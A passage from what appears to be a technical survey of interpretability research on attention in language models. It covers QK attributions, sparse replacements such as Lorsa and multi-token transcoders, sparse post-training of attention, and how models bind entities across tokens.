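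The same heads respond to arithmetic. In "18+5=23?", latents at "23" for numbers spaced five apart interact with "5", raising the concordance heads' scores. With "6" in place of "5", the interaction lowers them. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model computed the sum before checking the equation. They also found supporting evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads.

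### Limits of QK attributions

QK attributions decompose the attention score, but not the competition between tokens in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every token, including the negative terms that make a head avoid it. But they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so they search for them by hand.

Position is also missing, because rotary position encoding acts on W_QK and adds nothing to the residual stream. The method can use the correct matrix for each distance, but no latent in the list will represent "nearby" or "the previous token".

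Some of the latents in the list may also be hard to describe. Liu and Deng called a latent semantic if its strongest associated tokens were similar to one another and it affected only a few tokens strongly. In Gemma 2, the latents that failed this test had higher attention scores in most layers than those that passed, and they made up more of the highest-scoring latents. The early layers of Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse for latents that recognise input tokens. Labels based on associated tokens may therefore poorly describe many of the latents that direct attention.

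### Trained masks and written rules

A 2024 project trained new dictionaries for queries and keys instead of using existing ones. As Kamath and colleagues describe it, the training used a learnable mask over all pairs of latents and a penalty for keeping many of them. The dictionaries had to reproduce the attention pattern, so they could ignore score differences that the softmax makes irrelevant. If one token scores 5, for instance, it hardly matters whether another scores −10 or −20. In three layers of GPT-2 Small, the mask could remove more than 99.9% of the pairs while keeping the patterns close to the originals, though many of the remaining pairs were hard to interpret.

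QK attributions explain one prompt, whereas Friedman and colleagues (October 2025) wanted rules that apply to any text. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and used existing SAEs for the layer's input. In their basic rule, the skip-gram, a latent fires at one word if another word occurred earlier. For example, one latent in the first layer fires at "then" after an earlier "If". They also found counting rules, such as one in which a latent's activation tends to grow when "games" appears several times.

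The rules rely on the simplifying assumptions that one latent at each token is enough to decide whether a rule applies, and that the key-side latents that attract attention are also the ones the head copies. Friedman and colleagues give a counterexample to the second assumption. For a latent that fires when the previous word is an adjective, where the head attends depends on position, while what it copies depends on the word's meaning. Induction heads are another counterexample.

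### Contrastive covariances

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does without a dictionary. The researcher instead has to propose a property that might direct attention and construct prompts to isolate it. For each query q, one needs a key k⁺ that matches the query on this property and a key k⁻ that doesn't, with everything else as similar as possible. The method then computes

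ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

where E is the average over many examples. Whatever the matching and non-matching cases have in common cancels out. Singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that encode the property in the queries and in the keys. The number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the matrix's squared size gives the property's number of dimensions.

The first test of this method used small attention heads trained on artificial data with two known properties. The method found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both properties. In heads without enough room, the properties were represented in overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

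The next experiments used Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one, the prompt listed items from several categories, then asked for those in one category, such as fruits. Certain heads attend to the items in the requested category. In the three strongest such heads in Llama, each of five categories needed only one dimension. Swapping the corresponding parts of two keys moved attention from one item to another, such as from a fruit to an animal. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use other information.

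A second experiment concerned binding, the way a model keeps track of which things belong together. The prompts placed nine objects in nine lettered boxes and asked where one of them was. Nine heads in Llama attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They used two kinds of information:

- The order of the pairs, so that a question about the second object leads to the second box. This usually took two or three dimensions.
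- The identity of the object, so that a question about jam leads to the box that goes with jam. This usually took nine or ten dimensions.

Together these two parts occupy about a dozen of the 128 dimensions in each head. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

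The method can also divide each attention score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. In the paper's example, the order part gave some weight to one wrong box and the identity part gave some to another, errors that could easily go unnoticed after the softmax. The remainder measures how much of the score is unexplained, but the method can't identify what it consists of, because it finds only properties that somebody thought to look for. Even those properties may not be the units the model uses, since heads with enough capacity in the artificial task split each property into independent components.

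### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that needs neither a dictionary nor a prior guess about the relevant property. It explains why a head attends from one token to another as follows:

1. It splits the residual stream at a token into the outputs of all earlier components, namely the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs.
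2. It splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition. One component's output along one such direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients, a technique that adds up a function's sensitivity to its inputs along a path from a baseline to their actual values.
4. It removes the strongest signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

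Repeating this for the heads that produced the signals gives a circuit for the whole prompt. The method also addresses two of the gaps in QK attributions. It accounts for competition between tokens, because it works on the weight after the softmax, and it handles rotary position encoding by rotating the token vectors before applying a single QK matrix.

In the main test, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The average circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. A language model then wrote short descriptions of the signals, and a judge model checked whether each description fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones. This check is lenient, since a vague description can pass it, but the descriptions passed for only 31% of the signals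 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 63% in GPT-2 Small.

In one result, a head in GPT-2 Small attends to the right place for different reasons. It moves the recipient's name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. The signals mark the name as the second item in a parallel pair when it comes second, but carry more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. These labels come from automatic descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the signals also differ numerically.

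Franco and colleagues do not trace what causes an MLP to produce a signal, so a path that reaches an MLP stops there. Transcoders are designed for this part of the computation, so the two approaches complement each other.

### HeadVis and the behaviour of heads on ordinary text

Evidence from single prompts and narrow tasks does not show what the same heads do elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues named heads after their roles on one prompt but did not expect these to be the heads' only roles. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released HeadVis, an interactive tool that lets researchers check this. It displays a head's attention across a large collection of texts and calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They used it to study four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a dictionary of 10 million latents.

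One was a "fuzzy" induction head, which matches similar items as well as identical ones. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because latents for their shared vowel sound match. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head.

Another was a head from the multiple-choice circuit, though none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It also helped select labels in a sentiment task and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seemed to match two signals, one marking something as relevant and the other indicating that the model was about to mention it. But the latents involved were completely different each time. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, though they have no description of it precise enough to test on every example.

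A third head, in an early layer, has three unrelated functions. It attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". QK attributions for individual years suggested that it treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. When the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Listing the top latents on a few examples did not reveal this limit.

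The fourth head tends to attend between places that do not belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each described five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar (average cosine similarity 0.17). The head's query and key weights change this to −0.47, which suppresses attention between them.

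On ordinary text, the same head was harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". QK attributions showed a latent for Zambia at "a", where an earlier head had put it after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. Many other examples did not fit this pattern, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does.

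Similar tools now exist for models with open dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, offers HeadVis alongside Gemma Scope 2 on its *Gemma-3-12B-IT* page. Its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that list the main query-key pairs for each attention latent. These graphs use Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention.

### How much attention these methods have explained

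None of these projects measured what share of a model's total attention it had explained. The table compares what they examined instead.

| Work | Starting material | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Residual-stream SAEs | A handful of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Liu and Deng | Existing SAEs and model weights | Latents throughout three models, each in isolation and only for attention in the next layer |
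| Friedman and colleagues | SAEs on the layer's input and each head's output | 100 latents for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small |
| *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* | Prompts that isolate a chosen property | 3 category heads and 9 binding heads among the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests in Qwen 3 4B |
| Franco and colleagues | Model weights and activations | Mainly three short-sentence tasks in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B |
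| Luger and colleagues | A dictionary and a large collection of texts | Four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Explanations so far have been either broad or detailed, but not both. Liu and Deng found latents specialised for attention at every depth, but the effect of a single latent in isolation doesn't explain a whole attention pattern. Friedman and colleagues covered every head of a small model, but used an easy test for their rules. The most complete explanations, which include interventions at several steps, cover only particular prompts. HeadVis later showed that one of the heads in these explanations mostly does something broader.

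The share of heads that researchers have studied is also a poor guide to progress, because a head may not be the right unit to count. One head can have several unrelated functions, and Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads. Transcoders are an imperfect but usable way to divide a whole MLP layer into simpler units, but Luger and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to do the same for an attention layer.

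## Sparse replacements for attention layers

Several groups have tried to build an attention version of the transcoder, a wide and sparse layer that imitates an attention block using units simpler than the block's heads. Such a layer would fill a large gap in current attribution graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes circuit tracing as replacing a model's MLPs while keeping its original attention.

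### Attention superposition

Many researchers suspect that heads, the obvious units of an attention layer, are the wrong units for analyzing it. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a model has more attention functions than heads, and it packs several functions into one head, spreads one function over several heads, or does both.

Suppose a text contains "If" and "When", and the computation at a later token requires information only about "If". One head gives each word a weight of 0.5 and adds both weights along the same output direction. A second head gives "When" a weight of 0.5 and subtracts it along that direction, and the rest of its attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. The two contributions from "When" cancel, and the remaining 0.5 comes from "If". Neither head alone picks out "If", so a plot of either one's attention would be misleading.

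*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) collects several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis that attention heads exhibit superposition. Some heads do unrelated jobs. For instance, successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also help with acronyms. Earlier attempts to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90% of them. Some latents in attention SAEs draw on several heads. Researchers at Anthropic also built a toy model in which two heads carried five known functions, so superposition is at least possible.

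The observations from real models have other possible explanations. A head that seems to do several jobs may have one general function that nobody has described yet, as Luger and colleagues suspect of their multiple-choice head. A head may resist interpretation because the methods are poor. An SAE may use one latent for two separate things that usually occur together, because its training favors fewer active latents. It would be more informative to compare a sparse replacement whose units each use one head with one whose units can combine heads. If every function belonged to a single head, the first should work as well as the second.

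### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported several attempts at Anthropic to replace attention layers, and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. The first replacement was an attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained to produce the original layer's output from the same input. They hoped that each new head would perform one attention function.

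To keep the heads simple, they looked for a penalty on the size of each head's two circuits, and settled on this form:

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

Here ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be smaller for matrices that use few directions. The exponent is chosen so that the penalty favors putting unrelated functions in separate heads while keeping each function whole. Take β = 0.75, and suppose that every direction a function needs adds 1 to the norm. Two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with one query-key direction and one output direction, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads and (2 · 2)^0.75 ≈ 2.8 in a shared head. An induction function with four query-key directions and four output directions has a penalty of (4 · 4)^0.75 = 8 in one head. Dividing its output among four heads would raise the penalty to 4 · (4 · 1)^0.75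 ≈ 11.3, because each head would need the whole query-key circuit.

Some of the trained heads implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The layer was hard to scale to large numbers of heads, and it had many settings to tune with no clear measure for comparing them. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the approach could probably work, though not easily, and moved on to simpler experiments.

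### Multi-token transcoders

Their next design borrows the model's attention patterns and doesn't try to learn new ones. A multi-token transcoder reads the residual stream at every token of a text and predicts either the attention block's output or the residual stream after the whole layer. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes each latent's activation fⱼ at every token j, as in an SAE.
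2. Each latent has a learned loading ℓₕ for every head h in the layer. The loadings combine the heads' patterns into one pattern for the latent, which carries its activations to other tokens: gᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ ℓₕ aʰᵢⱼ) fⱼ.
3. A decoder multiplies each gᵢ by the latent's output direction and adds up the results.

If a latent has loadings of 0.5 on two heads, and those heads give an earlier token weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the latent gives that token a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The transcoder also has an artificial head in which every token attends only to itself, which lets a latent imitate computation at a single token, such as an MLP's.

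Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model. One latent attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Latents for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. Other latents attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, a pattern that no single head can produce because softmax weights are always positive. The researchers don't know what these latents are for.

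When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each latent to one head instead of letting it combine heads, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same error. They regard this as moderate evidence for superposition. The count alone is not conclusive, because a latent that can combine heads may lower it by merging two separate functions that often occur together. But on inspection, the restricted latents also attended more often between apparently unrelated tokens, which merging would not explain.

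To look for functions spread over several layers, Jermyn and colleagues then trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with separate SAEs for each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active latents for the same error. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. However, value vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. A latent for "this word is a surname" could therefore describe the values at both layers even if the heads in each layer used the surname for different purposes.

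In another experiment, they clustered latents by their head loadings to see whether attention functions come in distinct sizes. The clusters had a smooth range of sizes rather than falling into two groups, even though a skip-trigram moves one piece of information and induction may copy many. This makes it harder to decide how large a unit in an attention dictionary should be.

Multi-token transcoders can't explain why a model attends where it does, because they take the attention patterns from the model. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns with "QK diagonalization". They passed a head's queries and keys through separate encoders and let each query latent interact only with the key latent of the same index. The sum of these interactions had to reproduce the attention pattern. With one direction per latent, they struggled to match the patterns closely while using far fewer latents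 than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction latents accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more hardly helped. They suspected that a query-key match needs several directions at once.

Jermyn and colleagues at first preferred to trace circuits with multi-token transcoders rather than with SAEs on the attention output. The transcoders show which tokens each latent reads from and writes to, and each latent has fixed loadings on the heads. Adding attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs was only moderately useful, because their latents were often easy to guess from the rest of the graph. Kamath and colleagues later chose residual-stream SAEs over both methods because of the accumulating errors described above.

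### How Low-Rank Sparse Attention works

He and Wang's group returned to the idea of a wide layer that forms its own attention patterns. Their design, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces an attention block with thousands of very small heads, or units. Each unit reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Lorsa layer computes its output at token i as follows:

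1. It forms 256 attention patterns. Each comes from its own query and key matrices, with 128 dimensions as in the original heads, and serves 128 units.
2. Each unit turns the vector at every token j into a single value, vⱼ = w_v · xⱼ.
3. The unit adds up these values with the weights of its pattern: zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The number zᵢ is its activation.
4. The layer keeps the 128 units with the largest activations at token i and discards the rest.
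5. Each remaining unit multiplies zᵢ by its output direction w_o, and the layer adds up the results.

He and colleagues train Lorsa to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original attention block's output, given the same input. In this respect Lorsa resembles a transcoder more than an SAE.

A unit's activation is a sum over tokens, so each term is one token's contribution. If a unit gives two earlier tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.2, and their values are 5 and 1, the activation is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.7, nearly all of it from the first token. He et al. call this breakdown the z pattern. It includes both the attention weights and the values, while a plot of attention weights omits the values.

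They trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, sampling from 800 million tokens for each:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Independent query-key sets | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of each query and key | 64 | 128 |
| Units active on a token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original attention | 2.25 million | 64 million |
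| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa's units share query and key matrices in groups, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. If every unit in the Llama version had its own, a single layer would need about 34 billion parameters for queries and keys, several times as many as the whole model has. Lorsa has about a thousand times as many units as the original has heads but, because of the sharing, only eight times as many attention patterns. He et al. acknowledge that a group of units with shared matrices is almost the same as an ordinary head, apart from the sparsity.

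They would have preferred units that also match queries and keys along a single direction. But Lorsa's performance in Pythia-160M dropped sharply when they gave queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads have. It also dropped when they used fewer independent query-key sets than original heads. A single direction may be too little for operations such as induction. A one-dimensional match can test for one property, such as whether both tokens are linked to "black", but testing whether any two tokens are the same takes many such comparisons. The result is consistent with Anthropic's difficulties with QK diagonalization.

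### What the units do

He and colleagues found finer versions of many known heads. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", and others do so for last names or abbreviations. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add subtoken induction heads, which match characters instead of whole tokens.

A family of units in Llama-3.1-8B helps with arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three units identify 62 in the same way. These units move information about the numbers to the last token, and other parts of the model do the addition. Another group, which the researchers call thematic anchors, attends from every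 later token to words on a topic such as the presidency.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o describe Lorsa units and latents from attention SAEs of equal size in Pythia-160M, then predict from the descriptions alone where each would be active or which tokens it would read from. They used 100 units or latents for each group. In 24 comparisons across the layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. So its units are about as interpretable as SAE latents, at least in a small model. The test covers when a unit is active and which tokens it reads from, but not why it attends to those tokens.

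Lorsa can also be used to estimate how common superposition is. For each unit in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues counted how many of the original heads it took to account for 90% of the unit's output. It took one head for about half the units, two for a quarter, three for an eighth, and more for the remaining eighth. By this count, about half the units are spread across several heads, although the main text of the 2025 paper puts the share at about 25%.

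Even the higher figure may include cases that aren't superposition in the strict sense. The unit for "you" is divided almost equally between two induction heads. These may each do the same job, whereas in the example with "If" and "When", neither head does the job alone. Counting heads can't distinguish these cases, but switching off one head at a time and checking whether the other still does the job could.

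### Lorsa's limits

Lorsa's most serious limitation is that its attention patterns may differ from the original model's. Lorsa only has to match the output of the original block, and many different patterns can give the same output. An explanation of why a Lorsa unit attends to a token may therefore not apply to the original model.

He et al. tested whether the model's original query and key matrices would be good enough for Lorsa. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 12.4% with these matrices fixed, 11.2% when training could change them, and 11.3% when training started from random matrices. The researchers take this as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original matrices lack. This lowers the error, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the model itself determines where to attend. The version with fixed matrices stays closer to the model's own attention, and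 its error is only about one percentage point higher.

Sharing query and key matrices also limits how well units can be explained individually. Units with the same matrices have the same attention pattern on any text, so they all attend for the same reason. Their activations differ only because they read different values. He et al. found some groups whose units did related things and others whose units had no clear connection in meaning.

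Most Lorsa units are inactive, a problem that attention SAEs share. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, which don't account for the relatively small part of the available space that attention outputs occupy. It proposes assigning each group of units to one original head, starting the units inside the space that head uses, and copying the head's query and key weights. This sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

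Lorsa also treats each layer separately, so it can't represent a function that several layers share. It was meant to help with circuit analysis, but He and colleagues' early attempts failed to find Lorsa units that compose through queries or keys, as the two heads in an induction circuit do. They did trace a clear induction circuit in a two-layer toy transformer after replacing its attention with Lorsa and its MLPs with transcoders. Lorsa's reconstruction error is generally higher than that of attention SAEs, partly because Lorsa has to predict the result of a computation, whereas an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce.

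### Complete replacement models

A larger suite followed the design of the toy experiment. In February 2026, OpenMOSS, the team behind Llama Scope and Lorsa, announced "complete replacement models". The release notes for *Llamascopium*, its software for training dictionaries, describe them as combining transcoders and Lorsa to "fully sparsify language models". Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists the resulting suite, Llama Scope 2, as an April 2026 release. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that month in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users could generate attribution graphs with it.

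Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Neuronpedia labels the Lorsa dictionaries as having 16,000 units, with 64 active per token. The graphs show attention units as separate nodes alongside the transcoder latents.

The labels on these units don't always explain their attention. Neuronpedia labels one unit in the last layer "say 'replace'" because it makes words such as "replacement" and "substitution" more likely. That label describes the unit's output. To find out where the unit reads from, and why, a user has to look at its z patterns and query-key pairs.

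The word "complete" means that both attention and MLP blocks now have sparse substitutes, although normalisation does not. The substitutes may not reproduce the originals exactly, and Lorsa's attention patterns may not have the same causes as the model's.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how well a substitute reproduces the output of one block, measured for instance by its FVU. Replacement is how well the whole model works with the substitutes in place. It can be measured by how often the model's most likely next token stays the same, and by the KL divergence, which measures how far its predicted probabilities shift. Substitutes can rank differently on reconstruction and replacement. In that paper, transcoders had an FVU between those of two kinds of MLP with sparsified neurons, but a substantially higher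 KL divergence than any of the sparsified MLPs.

Replacement is the more demanding test for Llama Scope 2 because replacing every attention and MLP block of Qwen3-1.7B puts 56 substitutes in sequence, and each one receives input containing the errors of those before it. Low error in each block on its own would not show that the whole sequence works. Neuronpedia's page on the graphs gives no error measurements for single blocks or for the whole sequence, so a high-quality graph there shows a plausible route to the answer but not how much of the original computation it covers.

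Complete replacement models still need different designs for attention and MLPs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues for splitting a model's weights instead of its activations, because parameter decomposition methods apply to any architecture. These methods identify components of the weights that are unnecessary on a given input, and require that the model still work when any combination of them is removed. Earlier researchers used this approach to identify induction heads, but only in a toy model.

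### Making the model's own attention sparse

Another approach, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trains an existing model further to make its attention easier to explain. The method adds a gate for every pair of tokens in every attention head. The gate for tokens i and j opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero, whereas softmax alone can only make it small.

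Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. The penalty on open gates grows while the loss is below the target and shrinks when the loss rises above it. Another term keeps the new model's predictions close to the old model's.

The target losses were slightly above the originals, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At these losses, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. In GPT-2, most tokens in most heads therefore attend to nothing.

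The sparse models also had smaller circuits. On a task in which GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. The 16.1-fold reduction in token pairs mentioned in the previous section comes from ten attribution graphs in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, which used cross-layer transcoders trained separately for the sparse and original GPT-2. In the sparse model, working out which heads carried the edges of a graph took minutes instead of hours.

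These gains come from a different model, and a similar loss doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism. When the heads of both GPT-2 models are ranked by importance on two tasks, the top heads overlap by about 40–50%. The open connections in each sparse head and the strongest connections in the corresponding original head overlap by only about 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse model also almost stops attending to the first token in its later layers, while the original still attends to it.

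So a circuit in the sparse model is weak evidence about the original model. It can suggest which heads to examine, but a researcher would still have to switch off those heads in the original and check that its answers change as predicted. The paper claims no more than this, since it aims to reorganise the model's computation rather than preserve it.

Lorsa has a milder version of the same problem. It may also compute the right output differently from the original model, but it receives the original model's activations, and researchers can measure its error at every layer. Sparse post-training can change the activations themselves, and researchers can't tell from the loss where they changed.

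The problem disappears if a developer deploys the sparse model in place of the original, because the explanation then describes the model in use. Early results suggest that the sparse model may perform almost as well. The sparse OLMo came close to the original on a range of benchmarks. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B found a hidden piece of information 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary version given the same further training. However, the attribution graphs come only from GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would have been too expensive.

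## Features that involve several tokens

A standard SAE receives the vector at one token and nothing else. Its developers usually shuffle vectors from many texts before training, and the loss adds up the error at each token separately. Language models, by contrast, constantly combine information from several tokens. How much of this an SAE can capture depends on where the model keeps the result:

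- **A fact stored at one token.** In "Aunt Sally", the vector at "Sally" can record that the previous token was "Aunt".
- **A relation between tokens.** In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", Alice belongs with France. The vector at "Alice" can't record this, because "France" comes later.
- **Content spread over many tokens.** A passage may be about genetics without any one token that says so.

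### Facts stored at one token

When an attention head at "Sally" reads from "Aunt" and writes the result into the residual stream, the information from "Aunt" becomes part of the single vector at "Sally". Shuffling the vectors doesn't remove this information, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. Examples are the latents for names of aunts and uncles that Kamath and colleagues removed in their Aunt Sally experiment.

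Attention SAEs are well suited to finding such facts, since a head's output consists of information from the tokens it attends to. Kissane and colleagues examined one latent in a two-layer model that fires when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. For example, it fires at the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard". The researchers wrote a simple rule for such cases, and the latent's strong activations matched it well. In a million tokens, they found only 68 places where the rule applied but the latent did not fire, often because the text contained a stronger reason to expect another word.

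Direct feature attribution, which divides a latent's activation among the tokens behind it, can also separate the heads. Before the bias and threshold, the latent's input at token i is exactly this sum over heads h and earlier tokens j:

Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ (wₕ · vʰⱼ)

Here aʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vʰⱼ is the value, and wₕ is the segment of the latent's encoder direction that applies to head h. Suppose one head gives "board" a weight of 0.8 and the dot product of vʰⱼ and wₕ is 5, while a second head gives it a weight of 0.1 with a dot product of 4. The contributions are 4.0 and 0.4, so the latent fires mainly because the first head attended to "board". Kissane and colleagues also repeat the procedure at the source token to find which earlier latents supplied the information. The procedure can't trace back through MLPs, because they don't split into sums in this way.

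Given a sentence that introduces "John and Mary" and breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gives some milk, GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses some signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified it. Kissane and colleagues used the method to identify the signal by switching off the latents of the layer 5 attention SAE one at a time at the second "John". Switching off any one of three latents noticeably reduced the model's preference for "Mary", and all three seemed to indicate whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and".

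The researchers then tested this without the SAE. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a prompt that had other names and extra text at the beginning and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, relative to setting the outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The signal therefore depends largely on the word "and", although other cues may also contribute.

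This fact involves three tokens (the first "John", "and" and the second "John"), but a single vector contains it. Direct feature attribution doesn't explain how the heads came to attend to the earlier tokens, or why this fact makes later heads attend to "Mary".

Another result from the same SAEs shows how much this can hide. Two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small both perform induction, but one of them mostly requires two matching tokens in a row. When the researchers replaced the earlier of those tokens, that head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43. Both heads can write the same prediction, but their QK circuits respond to different conditions.

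### Relations between tokens

Some relations never need to be in one vector. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks the members of each pair with matching binding IDs. An ID is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word itself:

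- at "Alice": f(Alice) + b_person(1)
- at "France": f(France) + b_country(1)
- at "Bob": f(Bob) + b_person(2)
- at "Thailand": f(Thailand) + b_country(2)

To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose ID matches hers.

This account makes two predictions. First, if the activations at "France" contain only the country and its ID, then replacing them with activations from the first country in another text should make the model assign that country to Alice, which it did. Second, once the model has assigned the IDs, the positions of the words should not affect its answers. The researchers used the rotary position encoding to make the two people, or the two countries, appear to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, apart from a general bias towards the country in the later position.

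In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt changed the IDs themselves. They estimated the difference between the first and second ID from 500 examples, then added it at one token and subtracted it at the other. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fits the text, after correcting for general biases.

| IDs exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
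|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the two countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the two people | 0% | 1% |
| Between the countries and between the people | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The IDs also carried over to other tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, IDs from a task about who likes which food gave 80% accuracy on the question about cities.

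An SAE that recovered all of this perfectly would list "Alice" and "person in pair 1" at one token, and "France" and "country in pair 1" at another. Neither list contains the fact that Alice lives in France, which follows only from comparing them. The particular ID doesn't matter, since moving Alice and France to pair 2, and Bob and Thailand to pair 1, leaves the answers almost unchanged (last row of the table). Training on shuffled vectors makes the problem worse, because the SAE has no information about which vectors came from the same text.

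A list of separate directions may not suit binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of IDs also work as IDs, as long as the vectors for two entity-attribute pairs are far enough apart. If they are too close, the model confuses the pairs. An SAE would have to divide this continuous space into latents, and the boundaries between them might not match any distinction the model uses.

Later work found that models don't match items by order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Order was reliable for items near the beginning or end of the context but imprecise in the middle. There, the models relied more on a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the identity of its partner, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. The experiments with contrastive covariances also found separate parts for order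 and identity.

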